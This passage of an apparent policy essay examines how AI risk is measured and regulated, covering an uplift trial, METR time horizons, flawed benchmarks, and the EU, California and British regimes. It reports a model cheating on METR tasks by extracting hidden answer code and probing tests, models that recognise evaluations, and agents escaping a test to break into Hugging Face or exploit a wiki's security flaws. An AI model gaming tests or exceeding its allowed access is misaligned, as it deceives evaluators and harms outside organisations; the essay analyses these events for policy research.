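The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with language models completed all three, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant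 among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

Participants with models also got further through the procedures and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

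The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the actual rates were far lower. The 95 per cent interval for the main result runs from a 76 per cent reduction in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

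Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact. They estimated that the models increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is some evidence against a very large benefit for novices using those models, but it does not rule out a modest one.

The trial gives reason to doubt the benchmark in the imaginary statute. The models did very well on written biology questions, but novices who used them in the trial were not significantly more likely to finish the core work. This doesn't show that the models were safe, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models. On the other hand, the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop some attackers. Researchers also have not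 agreed on how much help to a novice is enough to matter, so even with a precise estimate, a legislator would not know where to put the threshold.

### Measuring how long a task AI can complete

Testing a model on software tasks costs much less than testing it on laboratory work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses software tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The model itself may take more or less time. The measure is relevant to whether AI systems could carry out AI research or act for long periods without supervision.

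METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, α rises with the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of α/β. With invented values of α = 6 and β = 1, and time in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes, but if α were 7 it would be 128. Modest errors in the fit can therefore change the horizon greatly.

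The human times are uncertain too. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, it had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

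The measure is therefore more reliable for a researcher who wants to know how fast AI is improving than for a regulator who wants to know whether one model has crossed a threshold. The regulator needs the model's level, which is less repeatable than the rate of improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tenfold increases on the scale are not equally difficult. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared that with how long the task took humans. Among tasks that took humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

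The task set also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, and fixed or dropped tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

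When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic setup. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

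| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A government could reach a similar judgement but would have trouble defending it in court as the application of a numerical threshold.

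Scores on METR's tasks are also a limited guide to performance on real work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs depend on prior knowledge and on judgements of quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on the company's own use of AI, estimates that its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some kinds of code. On this work the 50 per cent horizon was at most a few hours, well below METR's headline figures for leading models.

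Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes data like these as proof that METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The data do show that nobody should read a horizon as a forecast of performance on the job, as METR itself had already warned. The comparison is also rough, because an experienced employee finishes a task faster than the outside contractors METR timed, and because the figures are OpenAI's own estimates. Neither number measures harm, and a model with a poor record at routine research could still be dangerous if an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

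METR has since tried to fill some of these gaps with a new evaluation, published on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks like this improve construct validity, since research involves this sort of judgement, but the scores now depend on human opinion and cost more to produce.

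Access to a company's internal data does not remove the uncertainty either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent about eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A rule that imposed duties once the pace of progress had doubled could not have classified the company with confidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

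Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. She was applying a company's verbal definition to an uncertain estimate, which takes judgement no matter how good the data are.

### Faulty questions and short-lived tests

Some of the best-known benchmarks have had plainer defects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after human developers had checked them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems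 raise them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, also had errors. A revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The test can still confirm that a model is very good at mathematics, but it can no longer distinguish between leading models.

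Sound tests should be among the easiest to write in mathematics and software, since a proof or a program is either right or wrong. Tests for biological or cyber misuse are harder to write, and fewer outsiders can find mistakes in them because publishing the questions could be dangerous.

### The case for waiting for evidence

These problems are the strongest reason not to attach heavy duties to today's measures. If a legislature had restricted every model that outscored experts on virology questions in mid-2025, it would have relied on a signal that Hong and colleagues later could not link to success in the laboratory. The restrictions would have burdened developers, and officials might have spent their time on the wrong models.

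In 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which argues for rules that seek out evidence, quotes Casado's statement. It also quotes a more careful principle from Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who say that the more a policy commits a government to, the stronger the evidence of risk should be.

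Bommasani, who also co-wrote the California report, set out that position in more detail in the journal *Science* in July 2025, with 19 co-authors. The article's call for policy based on evidence is not meant to support delay. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained that the aim was to produce evidence faster so that a lack of it would not paralyse policymakers. He also noted that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The article's examples are tobacco companies, which played up scientific uncertainty, and fossil fuel companies, which misled the public about climate change.

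The scholars want governments to act now, mainly by obtaining information. Governments would encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, protect independent researchers who test models in good faith, and monitor harm after release. The scholars also recommend that governments agree in advance on how they will respond to particular evidence about AI, as they have in other fields, so that people who disagree about the likely findings can still agree on what should follow from them.

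That programme is hard to reconcile with Casado's advice, but the *Science* article also warns against relying absolutely on training compute or cost to decide who has which duties. Under the scholars' principle, California's disclosure duties need less supporting evidence than the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk.

### Whether validation can keep up

Casado's advice works only if researchers eventually understand the risks well enough for governments to act. If the technology changes faster than researchers can study it, they may never reach that understanding of the models in use at any given time.

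Hong and colleagues began their laboratory work on June 26, 2025, and published on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months later. New models came out during the trial, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. According to Newsroom America, METR's original horizons doubled about every four months. At that pace, ability at software tasks doubled about twice between the start of the trial and its publication, and more than four times by December 2026. Biological ability may have grown at a different rate, but a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

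Because of this delay, findings of danger stay useful for longer than findings of safety. If a trial shows that a model gives novices serious help, a more capable successor probably does too, unless its developer adds safeguards. But a successor may also give serious help when the trial found none. A government that allows everything until someone proves harm relies on the absence of findings of danger, which is weakest as evidence about the newest models.

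Researchers could run studies faster if they kept a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready. Repeating the same trial with each generation of models would at least show a trend. But with success rates as low as those in 2025, each round might need several hundred people to detect even a doubling of the rate. Written tests take far less time, but they are easier to game.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) raises a deeper objection based on gaming. It argues that measurement of AI is "inherently unstable", starting from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know which number they will be judged by, they work on the number instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen did this with software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. AI developers could do something similar, and models can also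 learn to perform for a test without any engineer telling them to. Researchers have already found leading models that can tell when they are being evaluated.

Gasser and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would help only for a while. They note that the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 disclosed that their training data contained test questions. They would have institutions study how each measure fails, use several measures that check one another, and let every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. They compare the problem to the flaw in the Hubble telescope, whose mirror had the wrong shape because the contractor had checked it with a faulty instrument and nobody had made an effective independent check.

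Their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one they make. They write that nothing stops a model from adapting to an AI evaluation, but a developer can't train on questions that an independent evaluator keeps secret. A wet-lab trial is even harder to game in the developer's favour, although a model could withhold help from people it took for test subjects. Some tests therefore stay useful longer than others, but these tend to be slow and expensive, and regulators don't yet have a measure that is both quick and hard to game.

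Even the weaker claim counts against waiting. If a validated test stays valid only until developers adapt to it or models become too capable for it, a government that waits for lasting validation will never act. Anyone who still wants to wait would need to say how good a measure has to be, for which duty, and by what date the government should act without it. Some companies have already had to answer a version of that question, when a test could not rule out a dangerous capability.

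The same instability undermines capability thresholds that legislators adopt early. Suppose a statute passed in January 2026 had required safeguards for any model with a METR time horizon above 16 hours. By May the regulator would have learned that METR considered measurements in that range unreliable. In June it would have had to choose between two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, which would have exempted the model, and 71 hours, which would have covered it. An expiry date like the one Gasser and colleagues propose would have removed the unreliable measure but left the statute without a trigger until someone built a replacement.

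## The case for starting early: capacity, data and norms

If no measure of AI risk stays valid for long, a government may do better to adopt a rough threshold now and learn from it. Supporters of early thresholds expect officials to gain skills, researchers to gain data, and companies to form habits that later rules can build on. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

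### From a threshold to a better rule

Suppose a statute requires every developer to notify a government office when it trains a model using more than 10^25 operations. The government then has a reason to hire people who can tell a serious risk assessment from a thin one, and the office has a list of companies to contact. Officials will get better at noticing what an assessment omits as they read more of them. These benefits depend on the legislature funding the office and on officials reading the reports.

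The claim about data starts with the same notifications, which show how many very large models exist. If newspapers report three break-ins by AI agents in a year, researchers need to know how many models were running to work out how common such events are, and the notifications supply that number. If developers also hand over test results, researchers can check whether the models with the most worrying scores later caused the most trouble, which is evidence that today's benchmarks lack.

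A register of large models would still teach slowly about rare events. Suppose 30 registered models go a year without a serious incident, and each had the same independent chance *p* of causing one. The probability of such a clean year is:

(1 − p)^30

If 30 models run for a year without a disaster, that rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only annual disaster rates above about 9.5 per cent per model. With 200 models, the limit drops to 1.5 per cent. Analysts expect roughly 30 models above 10^26 operations in 2027 and 200 in 2030, so even a perfect register could not establish within a year or two that large models are safe. Near misses would provide evidence sooner because they are more common than disasters.

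The register would leave out models below 10^26 operations, so officials also could not use it to check whether 10^26 was the right threshold. They could fix this by testing a random sample of smaller models or by taking incident reports from developers of every size.

The claim about norms is that early rules lead companies to set up internal procedures. A developer that has to publish a safety framework will put someone in charge of it, and one that has 15 days to report an incident needs a way for engineers to report it to the lawyers. Once these procedures exist, legislators can tighten the standard without making companies start from nothing. But companies may satisfy the law with documents that change nothing, or they may already have set up the same procedures without it.

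### Rules that look for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the fullest case for regulating in order to learn. They argue that governments that wait for evidence will get a skewed sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

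Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler bias in its associations is harder to find. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes.

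The people who produce the evidence may have interests of their own. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for strong evidence before highly committal policies. They report that five of the 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list, and that a later disclaimer mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them.

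Casper and colleagues, like the *Science* article, draw their historical examples from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress, who made a similar point about AI in opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which.

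The comparison is a poor guide to whether a particular demand for evidence is wrong, because the danger turned out to be real in both examples. A fair test would also include technologies that people feared but that proved mostly harmless. Researchers had also linked smoking to disease by 1965, whereas the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties is still indirect.

The stronger part of the argument rests on a distinction between two types of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. *Process* rules govern how developers work, such as a duty to register a model or document its risks. Food law has both types, such as ingredient bans and nutrition labeling requirements. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules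 sooner.

They apply this distinction to compute thresholds. If a threshold leads only to registration, at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible" beside the possible harms of AI. They add that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

The paper lists 15 goals for such rules. Several would produce data that outsiders cannot otherwise get:

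- Developers would register their most advanced systems even if they never release them.
- They would document how much computing power they use, who provides it and where it is.
- Independent evaluators would assess the systems and report what access they had and how they worked.
- Developers would monitor the use of their systems after release and report substantial incidents promptly.
- The public would get redacted versions of the documents, and regulators the full text.

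Casper and colleagues describe all 15 goals as process rules, but some take more work than others. A company can register a model in an afternoon, while an independent assessment may take weeks of its engineers' time. Some goals also depend more on thresholds. A government has to define "frontier" developers before it can require them to register, but it can set up a research institute, another of the 15 goals, without that definition.

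Mandatory documentation may also change what companies write down. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about recording dangers, because a plaintiff can use the record in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case over a car's fuel tank, internal documents about the risk helped the plaintiffs win. Under voluntary transparency, a company can protect itself by not investigating. Casper and colleagues would remove that option by requiring documentation and letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. Companies would still have an incentive to write bland assessments, which is one reason the regulator needs staff who can recognise them.

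### When "act to learn" proves too much

A sceptic can object that almost any rule teaches something, so the wish to learn could justify any rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 developers each spend $1 million a year on reports, and the reports give officials a 5 per cent yearly chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. The expected benefit is $50 million a year, against a cost of $30 million. If the accident would cost $100 billion, the reports would break even with only a 0.03 per cent yearly chance of preventing it. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so a supporter of the rule can always pick numbers that favour it.

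Casper and colleagues answer a related worry, that reporting duties are a slippery slope to heavier regulation. They grant that regulation does creep, but argue that here it would do so only if people read the reported evidence and were persuaded by it. They say a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. This is a good answer to companies that fear what their own reports would reveal, but it doesn't help a legislature decide which reports to ask for.

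Their distinction between process and substance gives a better answer if legislators apply it strictly. If legislators banned training runs above 10^26 operations, officials would learn little about such models because companies would not build them. Officials would learn much more if companies had to report how the models behave, and the companies could continue their work. The goal of learning therefore favors reporting requirements over bans.

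Legislators could also require any rule with this purpose to specify the question it should answer, the office that will read the answers, the findings that would justify tightening or loosening the duty, and the date it expires unless renewed. A duty to report every escape from a test environment could meet this requirement, since officials want to know how often escapes happen and whether better containment reduces them, but a duty to file a general annual safety statement probably could not. The existing rules are a chance to see whether reporting duties have answered such questions in practice.

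### What the American order left behind

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months and added little to public knowledge. After nine months, no developer had officially reported a model above the order's general threshold. The Department of Commerce proposed a rule on reporting models and computing power in 2024, but Casper and colleagues wrote shortly after the order was revoked that the proposal might stall permanently. Companies may have given officials useful information in confidence, but the order did not produce a public set of reports that researchers could use to test the threshold or design a better one.

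The order failed to produce data more because of its legal form than because of its reliance on a compute threshold. A president can revoke a predecessor's order on the first day in office, but a reporting duty has to last for years before officials can compare one generation of models with the next. The government's AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers, outlasted the order and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

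### The European AI Office

The EU's threshold has a longer record. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that the duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2, 2025, and that the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the AI Act but left these duties unchanged. But the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year.

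The European Commission says its AI Office spent that year receiving information from developers of the most advanced models and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission's description doesn't include the number of models that developers notified. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how often large models cause incidents, which was one of the main reasons for having a register.

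On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prepared for that date by building the structures and skills it needed. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts held its first meeting. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in information that companies leave out of their own reports.

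This is the best evidence that a legal duty can lead a government to build capacity, since the office needed these resources to do a job the Act had given it. But the same Act shows that a legal duty with a deadline is not enough. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to complete the administrative step of naming a single point of contact for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of theirs, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

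The AI Office is small for its task. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people and that limited staff and budget have hampered enforcement. The newsletter also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

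The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of the new powers taking effect, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It probably sent them on August 24, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had reported on them by August 26.

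The requests to more than 30 companies may have been largely about copyright rather than safety. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk, so if Mondaq's account is right, the figure of 30 is weak evidence of what the 10^25 threshold achieved.

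The threshold affected which questions companies had to answer. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the EU, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about the duties that apply only to them. Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", the Act lets the Commission require the documents it needs to check compliance for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq. By contrast, a company can decline a simple request about some AI systems, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply.

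Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October, and notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The office now has competing companies' answers to similar questions, which it had not obtained through voluntary conversations. Whether it can use them to write better rules depends on its small staff and on how frank the companies were.

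### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI systems attacked or misused other organisations' computers. These events directly test the claim about data, because the EU already required developers to report serious incidents involving models above the compute threshold, unless they had rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.

The EU did not first learn of the best-known case through that duty. From July 11 to 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use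 its powers more actively, though it did not yet have them at the time of the attack.

Lawyers and journalists also disagreed about whether the Act covered the incident. The agents had escaped from a test, and the *New York Times* report that Uuk relays called this a murky area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The compute threshold cannot resolve this uncertainty, because a model far above 10^25 operations can still cause harm at a stage of development where the duty to report is in doubt.

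In another case, OpenAI did file a formal incident report. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German collaborative site for developers, to store results and exchange links and answers. In some cases they tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four researchers traced 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed the report and that officials were examining it.

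He would not say when the report had arrived. If OpenAI filed it before the researchers published, the duty gave the Commission information it would not otherwise have had. If OpenAI filed it afterwards, the duty still required the company to give its own account and describe its remedies, but outsiders had discovered the problem.

In a third case, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI did not file a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed this and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A vague definition weakens the data as well as the law, because a rise in reports could mean that there were more incidents or that companies had become more cautious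 about reporting.

So far, the EU's rules have done more to help officials follow up on incidents once they are public than to help them find out about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. In October it emerged that both were among the companies that had received requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Stegmüller writes in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office was seeking detailed information about incidents in the companies' cybersecurity tests.

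### The Code of Practice and company habits

The clearest evidence about norms comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so for most companies the compute threshold determines whether it applies.

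Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Even so, the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

Some of these habits predate the Act, as does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised risk assessments and staged releases, and use this as evidence that process rules would not be very burdensome. But if a rule is easy to comply with because companies already do the work, less of that work can be attributed to the rule.

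The Act and the Code added a common standard that companies cannot abandon as easily as their own policies. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A company that refused to sign therefore still has to explain how it complies with them. If the Commission later wants stricter tests, it can revise a document that companies' safety and legal teams already use.

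Companies also still make promises that no threshold requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work in its offices, with permissions close to those of its own risk staff and freedom to publish what they find. Constantin objects that much of Amodei's wider proposal was already law in the EU and that he never mentioned this. She is right about testing models and reporting incidents, but embedding outsiders goes further than the duties she lists. The commitment also followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, so public pressure probably explains more of it than a compute threshold does.

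### California's confidential reports

California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. These must cover the developer's capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects models from theft, and who in the company makes sure staff follow the rules. Readers can compare companies on each of these points, which was harder when every developer chose its own topics. The frameworks provide norms more than data, because they describe procedures, and a company can describe an excellent test without publishing enough results for anyone to judge it.

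The bill's incident reports could supply the data, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into a company's systems without injuring anyone, would probably have to qualify under that exception, and lawyers could argue over whether it does.

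Large developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. This duty fits the events of 2026 better because it covers models before the public can use them. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, once a year from January 2027. Officials may therefore know much more than researchers. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from using individual reports to check whether a benchmark predicts harm.

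### The British comparison

Britain built its capacity without a compute threshold. In 2023 the government set up an expert taskforce with £100 million and later that year turned it into the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. No British statute requires developers to submit models to it. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against 15 policy goals. They credited Britain with only one, having an institute, while the EU met nine in full and five in part.

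The institute nevertheless gained experience early by testing models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of tests they had run on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The EU's duties for such models did not begin until August 2025, and its AI Office could not demand access to a model until August 2026. Money, specialist staff and political support were enough to give Britain practical experience, so a government can build capacity without a threshold.

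But a voluntary institute depends on what companies offer. The Commission was in the same position in May 2026, before its powers took effect. Sharecast News (2026) reported that OpenAI was "proactively offering" it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities. Talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were still at an earlier stage after four or five meetings. An agency that relies on offers will learn most about the most cooperative companies, which may not be the ones it most needs to examine.

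Britain is also an imperfect control group. Companies that cooperate with its institute know that the EU and several American states have binding rules, and they may hope that a good record will keep other governments from adding more. Britain funded its institute unusually early and generously. Some finance ministries might not fund a comparable one unless their government had a legal duty to meet.

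The comparison suggests that funding and staff account for most of the technical skill, since Britain acquired it without a legal duty and most EU member states were slow to organise themselves even with one. A legal duty lets officials question companies that would rather not answer. The compute threshold only determines which companies owe that duty. A British statute could do without the threshold and require incident reports from every developer that has agreed to have a model tested, but a developer could then avoid the duty by refusing the test.

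## The risk of fixing a bad proxy in law

A compute threshold determines which companies have to answer a regulator's questions. If it covers the wrong ones, the error lasts until someone with the power to change the rule does so. Critics of early thresholds expect legislators to copy a number from one statute to the next, as three American states have done with 10^26, and to leave it in place after the technology has changed.

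### Proxies, purposes and speed limits

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock call a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrowed the word from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would do so by finishing the course quickly. Instead, the program drove in tight circles, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire, because it scored more by collecting the same bonuses again and again.

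Safety researchers distinguish what the designers wanted (win the race), what they wrote down (score points) and what they got (a boat going in circles). Winter and Bullock apply the same distinction to law. Legislators have a purpose, they write a rule that stands in for it, and the rule has effects once officials and courts interpret and enforce it. The rule is misspecified if those effects do not serve the purpose.

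Misspecification is different from vagueness. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park and asked whether it covered bicycles and toy cars. That rule is vague about such cases, but it may serve its purpose well. A threshold of 10^25 operations is much less vague, apart from disputes about what to count, but it can still select the wrong models.

A rule with known errors can be better than one that states its purpose directly, because it is clearer. Winter and Bullock borrow an example from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive safely. The limit is wrong for people who drive safely at 65 and for those who are dangerous at 40, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it consistently, which is much harder with "drive safely". Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off for AI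 as well, and think Biden's executive order almost certainly needed a proxy like compute to work at all.

Schauer's argument depends on a fairly stable relationship between speed and danger. A car at 55 miles per hour does about as much damage this year as it did last year. Training compute is closer to a case where each year's cars could do the same damage at a third of the previous year's speed. The limit would then have to fall to about 6 miles per hour after two years to give the same protection.

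### Locking in a number or a metric

A statute can lock in the wrong number, for example by keeping a threshold of 10^25 training operations when 10^24 or 10^26 would now serve its purpose better. It can also lock in the wrong metric, by continuing to count training operations when no threshold would select the right models.

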